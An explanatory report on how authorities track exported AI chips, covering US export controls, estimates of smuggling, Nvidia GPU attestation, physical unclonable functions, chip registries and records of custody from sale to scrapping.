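# Tracking, registries and location verification for AI chips

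## Why the location of exported AI chips is hard to know

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor for training or running large AI models. The best-known examples are Nvidia's data-center graphics processing units (GPUs), such as the H100 and the newer B200. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most capable AI chips to China and some other countries, but companies in much of the rest of the world could still buy them. A chip can therefore leave the factory legally and then be resold several times, for example from a distributor to a reseller to a cloud company in a third country, after which no authority can say where it is. Chip tracking covers the methods, some in use and some only proposed, for authorities to find out where chips are.

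Diversion is the movement of a controlled chip to a place or user that its export authorization does not allow. Most of it is commonly called smuggling. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, still maintained that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. On December 3, 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, gives a median estimate in *Diversion and resale* (2026) of 660,000 H100-equivalents (the computing capacity of that many H100s) smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The interval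 is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of the smuggling has been discovered.

### The controls and the agency that enforces them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, administers and enforces export controls on commercial goods that also have military uses. BIS has described the chip controls as a way to restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to manufacture chips "critical for military advantage". The first rule, of October 7, 2022, covered the chips and the computers that contain them, according to BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). Covering computers matters because the chips usually cross borders inside finished servers, which often hold eight GPUs each.

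The rules on which shipments are legal have changed several times since. The Commerce Department tightened the controls in October 2023. In April 2025 it added a license requirement for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had developed to comply with the earlier limits, and in July it lifted the restriction. Since January 2026 BIS has reviewed, case by case, applications to sell China chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, according to Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). In November 2026 it began to require licenses for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. That rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exempts companies with a US headquarters or a US parent if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. As a result, an H200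 in Shenzhen may be legal or contraband, depending on whether a license covers it.

To find out what happened to a chip after it was licensed and shipped, BIS relies on trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' voluntary disclosures of violations, and checks on buyers abroad. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who listed these sources in Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), said the system does catch smugglers but is struggling with AI chips. This is partly because BIS lacks money and partly because the information does not exist in any one place. The administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald (2026) argue in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that even this would not close the agency's resource gap. Tao Burga of the Institute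 for Progress, a think tank, said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips will end up after the first export.

### One chip, from design to data center

Nvidia designs its GPUs in the United States and pays a foundry, usually Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), to manufacture them. Because the chips are made abroad, they may never come within reach of US law enforcement. Feldgoise names this as one of two features of the trade that help smugglers. The other is the number of firms that handle a chip before it reaches the user.

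A foundry knows its customer, and since January 2025 BIS has required it to check that customer more closely. TSMC had made chips that ended up with Huawei, the Chinese technology company, and CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* presents this as an example of the weakness BIS wanted to fix. The resulting rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), applies to foundries and to the firms that package and test finished chips. Foundries must now send BIS quarterly reports on certain designers they work for. They must also presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-center chip unless they can rebut the presumption by a permitted route. BIS narrowed those routes in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote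 Access* (2026). These requirements concern who ordered the chip, so for a well-known designer such as Nvidia, they leave no record of where the chip goes next.

A server maker, such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE, then installs the chip in a server and keeps an invoice with the first buyer's name on it. If the server leaves from the United States, the exporter must first file the shipment's details in the Automated Export System, a government database that BIS can consult. A server that goes straight from a factory in Taiwan to a warehouse in Malaysia generates Taiwanese and Malaysian customs papers instead.

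Some customers buy chips directly from Nvidia or the server maker, and others buy through distributors. Only a few distributors are large (TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics), and distributors rarely sell to the final customer. They sell to smaller resellers scattered around the world. Each firm keeps its own purchase orders, invoices and shipping documents. Put together, these would form a chain of custody, the documented sequence of parties that have held a chip, but they are spread across many companies and several jurisdictions. Avellar and Grunewald consider it infeasible to trace every chip and propose that auditors trace a random sample. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, chip companies once solved this problem by having employees watch over a production run, follow the chips to their destination and account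 for every sealed crate. That was expensive, and it is hard to imagine doing it for millions of chips.

The chips' last stop is a data center, which may belong to a university, a large cloud company or a neocloud (a cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips). The operator knows better than anyone what is in its racks, but US rules mostly do not require it to keep an inventory log. Data Center Validated End Users, a group of operators that BIS has approved in advance, are the exception and must keep such logs and report twice a year. For other operators, BIS has the quantities and names on license applications and export filings. It can use these to keep a running total of shipments, but not to list what is in the building today. Nvidia itself will require certain overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

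A company's inventory can fall well short of its imports, as the case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but when Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it counted the equivalent of about 86,000. The other 50,000 could be in China, in storage, or in a building that Nvidia did not visit, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none of them. It is also unclear who ultimately owns the company. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the investigative nonprofit C4ADS, found a network of ultimate owners with possible ties to China.

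### Who answers for a diverted chip

Under the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what happens to a chip after a distributor or reseller sells it, unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller intended to divert it. The regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability of diversion, and BIS may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard or willful avoidance of the facts.

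In practice, the standard requires a seller to make inquiries when it sees "red flags", such as an order that does not fit the buyer's stated needs or a configuration unsuitable for the declared location. A seller also may not "self-blind", for example by telling its sales staff to discourage customers from talking about the end use. In May 2025, BIS published further guidance on diversion tactics, with warning signs specific to data centers and to firms that rent out computing infrastructure, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*.

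The knowledge standard applies to the seller's state of mind at the time of the sale. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) kept close to this standard. He told the senators he believed that Nvidia had never sold controlled chips to a buyer it thought "was diverting or would divert" them to China, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so. Both statements could be true even if all the missing Megaspeed chips were in China. The standard gives a seller good reason to check a customer carefully before the sale, but much less reason to check again a year later.

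Foreign resellers are liable too, because the US rules still apply to the chip wherever it goes. A Malaysian firm that ships a controlled GPU to China without a license breaks US law, and BIS can fine it unilaterally. A criminal case is harder because the Justice Department needs an indictment and then an extradition, and much of the evidence is in company records abroad, which US officials may be unable to see without the local government's help. Sometimes there is nobody left to pursue. Erich Grunewald told Transformer that a shell company or distributor usually imports the GPUs legally into a third country, then someone relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears.

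Location data would presumably change the seller's legal position as well as the investigator's. A chip designer that had received reports of a customer's last thousand chips leaving Malaysia could hardly claim ignorance when the same customer ordered more. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) goes further and recommends making a single body (BIS itself, the chip designers or a trusted third party) responsible for knowing where each chip is meant to be and verifying that it is there, however often the chip changes hands.

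### Location, user and use

Where a chip is, who controls it and what it is used for are separate questions, though arguments about tracking often conflate them. Avellar and Grunewald distinguish end-location, end-user and end-use verification, which require different evidence. An inspector can establish a chip's location by reading serial numbers in a server room. To identify the user, an exporter has to examine corporate filings and shareholdings, because buyers with something to hide use shell companies. Verifying the use requires comparing the customer's declared purpose with its actual business, or checking a cloud provider's billing and allocation records.

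A chip can pass one of these tests and fail another. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might be running cloud services for an American company or, at the same address, might belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. US law also restricts location itself, so an H100 in China without a required license is a violation whoever runs it. For that reason, the article's doubt about the whole idea of tracking seems too strong. But its objection is sound on the other two questions, and it has become stronger since November 2026.

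Until then, a Chinese company could generally rent time on chips in, say, a Malaysian data center without anyone breaking the export rules. BIS (2026) aims to stop companies from getting around the controls on physical shipments this way. An exporter needs a license if it has knowledge that its chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online retailers. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it works on. About 760 H100s reach this threshold. A data center can cross it by signing a new customer, and chips already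 installed at a verified address then need a license that they did not need before.

Tracking establishes where a chip is. Location verification is any method that gives an outside party evidence of where a chip is, such as an inspector's visit or an electronic signal. The best-known electronic method is delay-based location verification, which some writers call ping-based. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a message and measures the round-trip time, the time until the reply arrives. No signal travels faster than light, so this time puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. The chip signs its reply with a device key, a secret cryptographic key that is unique to the chip and stored in its hardware. A statement about a chip's identity and configuration signed with this key is called an attestation. A US bill, the Chip Security Act, would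 require location verification for exported AI chips.

Tracking can partly help identify who is using a chip. A chip registry is a database that links each chip's identifier to its declared owner and location, which gives an investigator a name to start from, though the declared owner may be a front company. Neither a registry entry nor a timed reply contains any information about what the chip is computing.

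### Declared and undeclared chips

All these methods start from a list of declared chips. Avellar and Grunewald point out that inspectors can confirm that the right chips are in a building only if they have a record of which chips should be there. A landmark server can measure response times only for chips that are switched on and connected to a network. Tracking can therefore check declarations, but it cannot by itself find an undeclared data center. It can reveal that a declared chip has gone missing or stopped responding, which is a useful lead, although an unresponsive chip may also be broken, in a warehouse or on a truck.

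Nuclear inspectors faced the same limit in Iraq. In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on routine inspections of particular facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. The agency later began to consider a broad range of information about a state's nuclear capabilities and to adapt its inspections accordingly.

Much AI chip hardware is undeclared from the start. The installed base, meaning all the chips already shipped and still usable, includes chips that smugglers have already moved and many lawful ones that no registry covers. Finding the smuggled ones takes other kinds of evidence, such as trade statistics. A comparison in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The mismatch is consistent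 with about $3 billion of smuggled chips, but it doesn't identify any individual chip. Kondi searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, bundled into much larger contracts. That would be a tiny fraction of $3 billion worth of chips, but Kondi counted only those explicitly mentioned in the available documents. Findings like Kondi's show that restricted chips have arrived, but to learn which sale let a particular chip through, an investigator would still need its serial number and a custody record to match it against.

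## How an individual chip is identified

A serial number is easy to record but also easy to fake. According to Nvidia's guide for customers (2023), each GPU has a sticker with its serial number and a bar code, and an administrator can also read the number with Nvidia's software. Anyone with a label printer can put a copy of the sticker on another card, so an inspector who finds the eight expected numbers in a server can't be sure that they are on the original GPUs. Reading the numbers through software is somewhat better, but the operator controls the computer and can alter its output.

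To identify the chip itself, a verifier needs something the operator cannot easily copy. Current Nvidia data-center GPUs have a secret device key in the silicon for this purpose, and they can prove they hold it without revealing it.

### Die, board, server and rack

The word "chip" can refer to several objects. The die is the piece of silicon that does the computing, and some products, such as the B200, have two dies in one package. Nvidia mounts the package on a module or board. For eight-GPU servers, it supplies the modules already fixed to a baseboard, and a server maker adds the chassis and the rest of the machine. The servers then go into racks at the data center. The sample output in Nvidia's guide has separate entries for the GPU, its board, the baseboard and the chassis, though the chassis entry is blank.

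Nvidia's *Device Queries*, a reference for programmers, distinguishes a board's serial number from a GPU's "globally unique immutable" identifier (UUID). GPUs on the same board can share a serial number. In the manual for its command-line tool, Nvidia recommends that users who want consistency use either the UUID or the GPU's bus address. The bus address is useless for tracking because it describes the slot, so a different GPU in the same slot would have the same address.

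Servers have identifiers too. Nvidia's monitoring software collects an identifier for the machine along with the UUID and serial number of each GPU, according to the company's *Data Collection Rationale*. The machine may be virtual, so its identifier does not necessarily correspond to a particular physical server.

The closest thing a rack has to an identity is a list of its parts. Nvidia ships a switch tray, the unit that connects servers, with its own signing key in a separate security chip. Nvidia also installs a certificate in each ConnectX-9 network card during manufacturing, according to its *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. A verifier could record which GPUs, cards and switches belong together and ask about any change. But a smuggler can remove a GPU module from a server and leave the rest of the rack behind, so the GPU's own identity matters most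 for export enforcement.

### Attestation, step by step

Attestation relies on pairs of keys. A private key produces signatures, and anyone with the matching public key can check them, but nobody can feasibly calculate the private key from the public one. Nvidia has not published its full design. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of it from patents, open-source driver code and experiments on an H100. In outline, the process works like this:

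1. During manufacturing, Nvidia burns a unique device key into fuses on the die. Nobody can change it afterwards, and only a security processor inside the GPU can read it.
2. Nvidia signs a certificate for the matching public key. This certificate is part of a chain that leads up to Nvidia's root certificate, which the company signs itself.
3. When the GPU starts, it computes hashes (short digital fingerprints) of its firmware and mixes them with its fused secret to derive another key pair, the attestation key. The device key signs a certificate for the attestation key.
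4. A verifier collects the five certificates in the chain. It substitutes its own copy of the root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one, and asks an Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.
5. The verifier sends the GPU a nonce, a fresh random number.
6. The GPU returns a report that contains the nonce and 64 records of its firmware and configuration, signed with the attestation key.
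7. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the records with reference values that Nvidia publishes for each firmware and driver version.

The GPU sends back the records *m* and the signature *s* = Sign(*a*, *n* ‖ *m*), where *a* is the private attestation key, *n* is the nonce and ‖ joins two strings. The nonce prevents replay. Without it, an operator could save a valid report while the chip was in Malaysia and present it again after selling the chip. If *n* has 256 random bits, the verifier will in practice never repeat a nonce, so an old report will not match the new one.

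### What a valid reply proves

A valid reply proves that a holder of the certified key answered after the verifier sent the nonce. If the key has never left the chip, the reply came from the chip. Nvidia also describes the purpose of attestation narrowly, as proof that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic firmware. Proof of authentic firmware is useful for tracking because a verifier that times a chip's replies needs some assurance that nobody has replaced the firmware that handles them.

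The reply does not show where the chip is, who owns it or what it is used for. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists every result that the verifier reports, including whether the nonce matched, the status of the certificates, the hardware model, the firmware version and a unique identifier, but no field gives a location, customer or workload. If a company claimed that a GPU was in Johor when it was in Shenzhen, it could forward the nonce to the GPU over the internet and send back a valid signature. Forwarding would take time, which is why delay-based location verification measures how long the signed reply takes.

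Mobile phones offer a partial precedent. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites the IMEI, an identification number that each phone sends when it joins a network. The network checks the number against a list of stolen phones and can refuse the connection. The phone only reports a number and does not prove that the number is its own, so IAPS's description of this as a form of remote attestation seems generous. In that respect an IMEI is closer to a serial number. Blocking is more effective for phones than for GPUs, though, because a stolen phone is of little use without a connection, whereas a GPU can keep computing even after Nvidia revokes its certificate.

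A factory key can also partly make up for missing paperwork. Erik Wood of Infineon, a German chipmaker, told Semiconductor Engineering that the company had looked in 2020 at what it would take to build location tracking into its chips, with the final programming done in secure rooms at a subcontractor. That would have raised the price of a $2 microcontroller to $5. Infineon instead relies on a key that it installs at the factory. A customer can use the key to confirm that a chip is Infineon's and that nobody compromised it on the way, but not to find out who held the chip in between.

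All of this depends on trusting the maker, Nvidia, which issues the certificates, answers queries about whether they have been revoked, and publishes the reference values. Even Intel's verification service forwards evidence from Nvidia GPUs to Nvidia for checking and returns an error if Nvidia's service is down. A government that did not want to depend on one company could have another body certify the same chips. A specification from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes designs for data-center hardware, allows more than one authority to certify a device's identity. The ConnectX-9 already has spare slots for customers' certificates.

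### Which chips support attestation

Nvidia added the necessary parts gradually. According to Nvidia, its Volta GPUs already authenticated their firmware, and Turing and Ampere added encrypted firmware and a way to revoke old versions. Hopper, the generation of the H100, was the first with a root of trust on the die (the fixed hardware on which all later checks depend) and a startup process that the GPU can attest. The A100, an Ampere GPU, therefore has a serial number and a UUID but no comparable way to prove its identity. A November 2024 answer in the developer-forum thread *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?* described attestation on Ampere as more of a proof of concept and said that support was "effectively just Hopper".

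| Nvidia generation | Example | Attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Volta | V100 | None |
| Ampere | A100 | Proof of concept only |
| Hopper | H100, H200, H20 | In confidential mode |
| Blackwell | B200 | In confidential mode, or through Nvidia's monitoring software outside it |
| Vera Rubin | Rubin GPU | Through Nvidia's monitoring software |

Confidential mode is a setting that hides a customer's data from whoever runs the server. It also requires a suitable Intel or AMD processor, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur's *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (2025). The first step in Nvidia's developer guide *Attestation* is to create a confidential virtual machine, an isolated software environment that even the server's administrator cannot look into. Many operators have no other reason to create one, and the encryption slows transfers between the processor and the GPU. The attestation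 process is the same for a single Blackwell GPU as for a Hopper one, according to Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*.

For tracking, it matters more whether a chip can attest during ordinary operation. Nvidia's monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, supports Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but Nvidia offers attestation only on the last two. The software's installation guide, *RPM Installation*, specifies that this attestation is for systems outside confidential mode and that Hopper GPUs run without it. Hopper GPUs do have device keys, so the obstacle is presumably in the software or firmware rather than in the silicon. The gap is significant because the H100 and H200, both Hopper GPUs, make up much of the installed base that smugglers have drawn on. The H20 and H800, which Nvidia designed for China, are in the same position, and Nvidia's release notes list them among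 the GPUs with a confidential mode.

Other makers are harder to compare. AMD's best-known attestation system, part of its Secure Encrypted Virtualization, covers virtual machines on its server processors. It can identify the processor but can't show whether someone has removed the accelerator next to it. AMD also advertises hardware-integrity checks for its Instinct MI350 accelerators, though a documented procedure that outsiders can run would be more useful to a regulator. In 2022 AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that chip designers can build into their products. If they all adopted it, a verifier could check accelerators from several makers in much the same way.

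Google has mostly rented out its AI chips, called TPUs, from its own data centers. Each server there contains a security chip, Titan, that gives a cryptographic identity to the server rather than to its TPUs. This is adequate while Google holds the hardware and keeps its own inventory, but less adequate for the TPUs it has begun to place in other companies' buildings.

In 2024, researchers at Huawei proposed an attestation design for the company's Ascend accelerators, but the proposal does not show that the chips on sale have it. Even if they do, a foreign verifier would have to trust Huawei's certificates. This problem matters little for US export enforcement, since Huawei's chips are not American exports, but negotiators of an agreement that counted both American and Chinese chips would have to address it.

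### Physical unclonable functions

A key stored in fuses remains there when the power is off, and a well-equipped attacker might try to read it out. A physical unclonable function (PUF) avoids storing the key by deriving it from tiny manufacturing differences between chips. One common type uses SRAM, the fast memory found on most processors. Each memory cell has two identically designed halves, but one always comes out slightly stronger. When the power comes on, most cells settle at the same value every time, 0 or 1, depending on which half is stronger. The values of thousands of cells form a pattern that differs from chip to chip and that even the manufacturer cannot choose.

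The pattern is noisy, so two readings of the same chip typically differ in a few percent of the bits, while readings of two different chips differ in about half. A cryptographic key has to be exactly the same every time, so the chip needs error correction. At the factory, the chip takes a first reading *r*, picks a random codeword *c* from an error-correcting code, and stores *h* = *r* ⊕ *c*, where ⊕ gives a 1 wherever two bits differ. Later it takes a new reading *r*′ = *r* ⊕ *e*, where *e* marks the bits that changed, and computes *r*′ ⊕ *h* = *c* ⊕ *e*. If there are few enough errors, the code removes them and recovers *c*, which gives back the original reading as *r* = *c* ⊕ *h*. The chip hashes *r* to obtain its key. With a suitable code, an attacker who reads *h* learns too little to work out the key.

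A PUF changes very little for the verifier. The maker still has to record the chip's public key at the factory and certify it, and the chip still has to sign a nonce. A PUF cannot prevent the operator from forwarding that nonce to another country. Some programmable chips from AMD and Intel have used PUFs to protect keys, while Nvidia's H100 stores its device key in fuses. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes robust protection against tampering, possibly even by states, as essential for any governance mechanism built into hardware. PUFs help against one kind of tampering, the theft of a stored key, but researchers have attacked PUFs too.

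Manufacturing differences can also identify a chip that has no special circuit. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses small differences in the timing of a GPU's memory as a fingerprint. This method might eventually help identify older chips.

### Repair and replacement

Repairs can separate a GPU's identifiers. If a workshop replaces the die on a damaged board, the sticker stays and the serial number that software reads may stay too, but the new die has its own device key. A chip registry that listed only serial numbers would show no change, and the old die, if it still worked, could be running on another board without an entry. In a registry that listed only device keys, a known chip would disappear and an unknown one would appear. Recording both identifiers, and linking the old key to the new one at each repair, would solve this as long as the workshop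 reported its work honestly.

Replacing a whole module is simpler. The GPU's serial number and key then change together, while the server keeps its own number. Nvidia already collects GPU serial numbers, partly to handle warranties and returns, so it should know about the replacements it makes itself. It has no such record of repairs by independent workshops.

Some repairs don't change the key but can still cause attestation to fail. On certain Hopper GPUs, Nvidia permanently switches off faulty memory channels by programming fuses, which alters the measurements in the attestation report. Drivers older than version 550.127.05 do not recognize the change, so a genuine GPU in its declared location can fail the check. An enforcement agency would therefore need to know why a chip failed before treating it as suspect.

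Retired chips are a risk too. Maarten Bron of Keysight, which makes test equipment, told Semiconductor Engineering that someone who extracted the identifiers from a decommissioned chip could in theory give another GPU "an entirely different life". A verifier would accept the other GPU as genuine until Nvidia revoked the retired chip's certificate.

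## Registries and custody records from factory to disposal

A signed reply can prove which GPU answered, but an investigator also needs to know who is supposed to have that GPU. A chip registry would show this if owners reported every sale, move and disposal. BIS does not have one, though Avellar and Grunewald propose that it create one. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight plans for international AI agreements and counted a location registry in seven. The eighth, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), also includes one as part of its chain-of-custody system.

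### What a registry would record

Each record would need both the chip's serial number and the public half of its device key, since a repair can separate the two. It would also need the model, the owner, the site, any export license, and the chip's status, such as in use, in transit or missing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would add the ownership history and the declared use.

The chip designer is the obvious party to open the record, because Nvidia already certifies each device key at the factory. After that, these events would change it:

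| Event | Who reports it | Change to the record | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Chip designer | New entry | Output counts from the foundry and packaging firm |
| Sale or resale | Seller and buyer | New owner | Invoice and payment |
| Shipment | Sender and recipient | In transit, then new site | Waybill and customs papers |
| Installation | Operator | Server and site | Signed reply from the chip |
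| Move | Operator | New site | Carrier's records |
| Repair | Workshop | Old key linked to new key | Manufacturer's warranty file |
| Loss or theft | Owner | Missing | Police report or insurance claim |
| Scrapping | Owner and recycler | Destroyed | Certificate from a witness |

The buyer and the seller should each report every sale and shipment. If the seller remained responsible until the buyer confirmed receipt, it would have a reason to ask about a delivery that never arrived.

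Reporting repairs would add little work. Operators at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications replaced about 0.45 percent of their 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs a year, according to a study that Avellar and Grunewald cite. At that rate, a site with 100,000 GPUs would report about 450 replacements a year.

Clerks will make mistakes, so the registry needs a way to correct entries without erasing them. The simplest way is to add a correction with its date and author, and leave the old entry visible. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) mentions a proposal to use a blockchain, a shared ledger whose past entries are very hard to alter. This would prevent secret changes, but it would also make false entries permanent.

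Mistakes about which chips to include are harder to fix. As *ohgood a coordination body for compute governance* points out, removing a chip from a register later is easy, but finding and adding one that was never there is much harder. The same problem affects chips sold before the registry opens. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The other 4.5 million belong to smaller companies, unknown owners or owners in China.

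Access to a registry could follow the model of export filings, which BIS, the Census Bureau and Customs and Border Protection can consult but the government does not publish, for commercial and national-security reasons. A registry could also let prospective buyers of a used GPU check whether its owner has reported it missing, without revealing the owner's name. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recommends settling the privacy questions before a registry opens and suggests covering only certain chips or volumes so that few individuals are affected.

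### Who would run it

Yonadav Shavit made one of the earlier detailed proposals in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). An international consortium of governments would monitor the world's advanced chip factories, which then numbered fewer than two dozen, to count the chips they made. It would then track the wafers, the silicon discs that are cut into dies, to the packaging firms. If anything went missing, the last holder would be responsible. Once a chip reached its final owner, the consortium would record its identifier and owner in a directory, and update the entry when the owner resold or damaged the chip.

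Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States and its allies set up a registry that at first needs reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Full custody records and random audits would come later. Six companies are manageable, and together they make or buy a large share of the chips. But the first phase would not cover small resellers, which are a large part of the smuggling problem, so it would do more to measure the legal market than to catch smugglers.

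A registry run by the US government alone would have much the same difficulty. Before the 2024 election, the research organization Convergence Analysis found that Nvidia and AMD had more than 95 percent of the market for high-end AI chips, so BIS could register new chips by working with two or three companies. Sales between two foreign companies would be harder to cover, and Convergence Analysis saw no US precedent for making such companies report to the US government. It thought that BIS would have to expand the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to some goods made abroad with American technology, and that allies would object.

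Since October 2024, foreign companies that re-export chips to Data Center Validated End Users, the operators that BIS has approved in advance, have had to report those shipments to BIS twice a year. In exchange, they can ship without an individual license. This is a small precedent for a general registry, which would have to require the same reports from resellers who get nothing in return.

Nvidia could run a registry of its own chips more easily than anyone else, since it already issues the keys and collects serial numbers. It also has some leverage over owners because they want its support and software updates. However, it may prefer not to learn about every resale, because under the knowledge standard in the export rules its liability can depend on what it knows. Having Nvidia keep inventory records for buyers of AMD or Google chips would also be awkward.

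An international body could impose the strictest rules, if states agreed to them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would require member states to submit a register of their larger chip clusters within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. Before transferring AI chips, they would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval from a new technical body. According to the draft, the political will for such an agreement does not exist today.

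It defines a cluster as a set of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, so two eight-GPU H100 servers would fall just outside the definition. Member states would make "reasonable efforts" to notice when someone combined smaller holdings. Shavit would also exempt individuals as long as they owned only a small fraction of the chips. Such exemptions greatly reduce paperwork, but they become riskier as ownership spreads. *The Closing Window* (2026) therefore suggests selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and offering them cloud access instead.

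*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates chip registries as feasible in the near term, largely because so few factories make advanced chips. That seems right for the first entry in each record, but the later entries depend on thousands of buyers and resellers, and having few factories does little to make those entries easier to collect.

### Records that already exist

Besides the license and the export filing, an ordinary export from the United States often produces a customer's statement of intended use, the carrier's tracking data and a receiving report from the destination warehouse. Avellar and Grunewald propose that auditors check these records against one another. BIS has the authority to do this itself, but it is unclear how systematically it does so.

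One existing rule comes close to requiring a registry entry. According to eCFR's *High performance computers*, exporters of certain high-performance computers to listed countries must send BIS a report by courier by the end of the following month. The report includes the customer's name and address, the waybill number and the serial numbers of the goods. Only the exporter files, and only once, so if the customer resells the computer, BIS still has the first customer's name. Extending this duty to all exported AI servers would still give BIS a list of serial numbers and first owners without creating a new institution.

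Data Center Validated End Users have the most demanding inventory duties. A rule that BIS published in the Federal Register (2024) requires them to report their current inventory, when each delivery arrived and who received it, how they are using the computing power, and who their customers are. The report for January to June is due on July 15, and the report for July to December is due on January 15. If chips disappeared on January 1, BIS might not learn of it from a report until July 15, 195 days later.

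The rule also lets an operator move chips within a country only to another of its own approved sites, and requires separate permission to send them abroad. The exporter must give the operator a written list of what it is shipping, which BIS can compare with the operator's inventory. The rule does not name serial numbers among the list's required contents, though, and BIS expected only about ten applications under it.

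Malaysia, where many of these data centers are, introduced its own controls on July 14, 2025. The trade ministry, MITI, announced in *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) that all exports of such chips would need a permit. The legal text, MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025), is narrower. It requires 30 days' notice if the exporter knows or has reason to suspect that the chips are for a "restricted activity", which it defines in terms of weapons of mass destruction. A company sending GPUs to a Chinese chatbot developer might conclude that the directive did not apply. But in its *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025*, the ministry asks exporters to submit a form for any chip above the performance limits.

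The form has fields for the model, quantity, end user, intended use, route and carrier, but none for serial numbers. A Malaysian official could use it to check that the quantities on two documents agree, but not that the same GPUs were in both shipments. The controls cover exports and goods passing through Malaysia, including its free-trade zones, but not imports or sales inside the country. An individual who knowingly breaks them faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of 10 million ringgit. Malaysia listed the controls as still in force in a July 2026 notice to the World Trade Organization, *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)*.

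### One server, from sale to scrap

Suppose that an American company exports a server with eight H200s, under license, to a cloud company in Malaysia. The record can break at every later stage:

1. The license, the export filing and the waybill all describe one server with eight GPUs. If none of them lists serial numbers, someone could later present a different server as this one.
2. A clerk at the data center scans the serial numbers into the company's inventory. BIS gets no copy unless the company is a validated end user.
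3. Three years later, the company sells the server to a dealer across town. The server does not cross a border, so the Malaysian export rules do not apply. US rules still do, but they require no routine report. In BIS's files the cloud company is still the owner.
4. The dealer sells the server to a workshop in Thailand. If the dealer fills in the Malaysian form, it contains a model and a quantity. The dealer also needs US permission, but a dishonest dealer will not ask for it.
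5. The workshop takes the server apart, sells six working GPUs to three buyers and throws away the chassis. A registry that listed only servers would now mark this one as scrapped, while six of its GPUs were still in use.
6. A recycler takes the last two GPUs, which are faulty, and issues a certificate for the destruction of "2 GPUs". It then repairs one and sells it.

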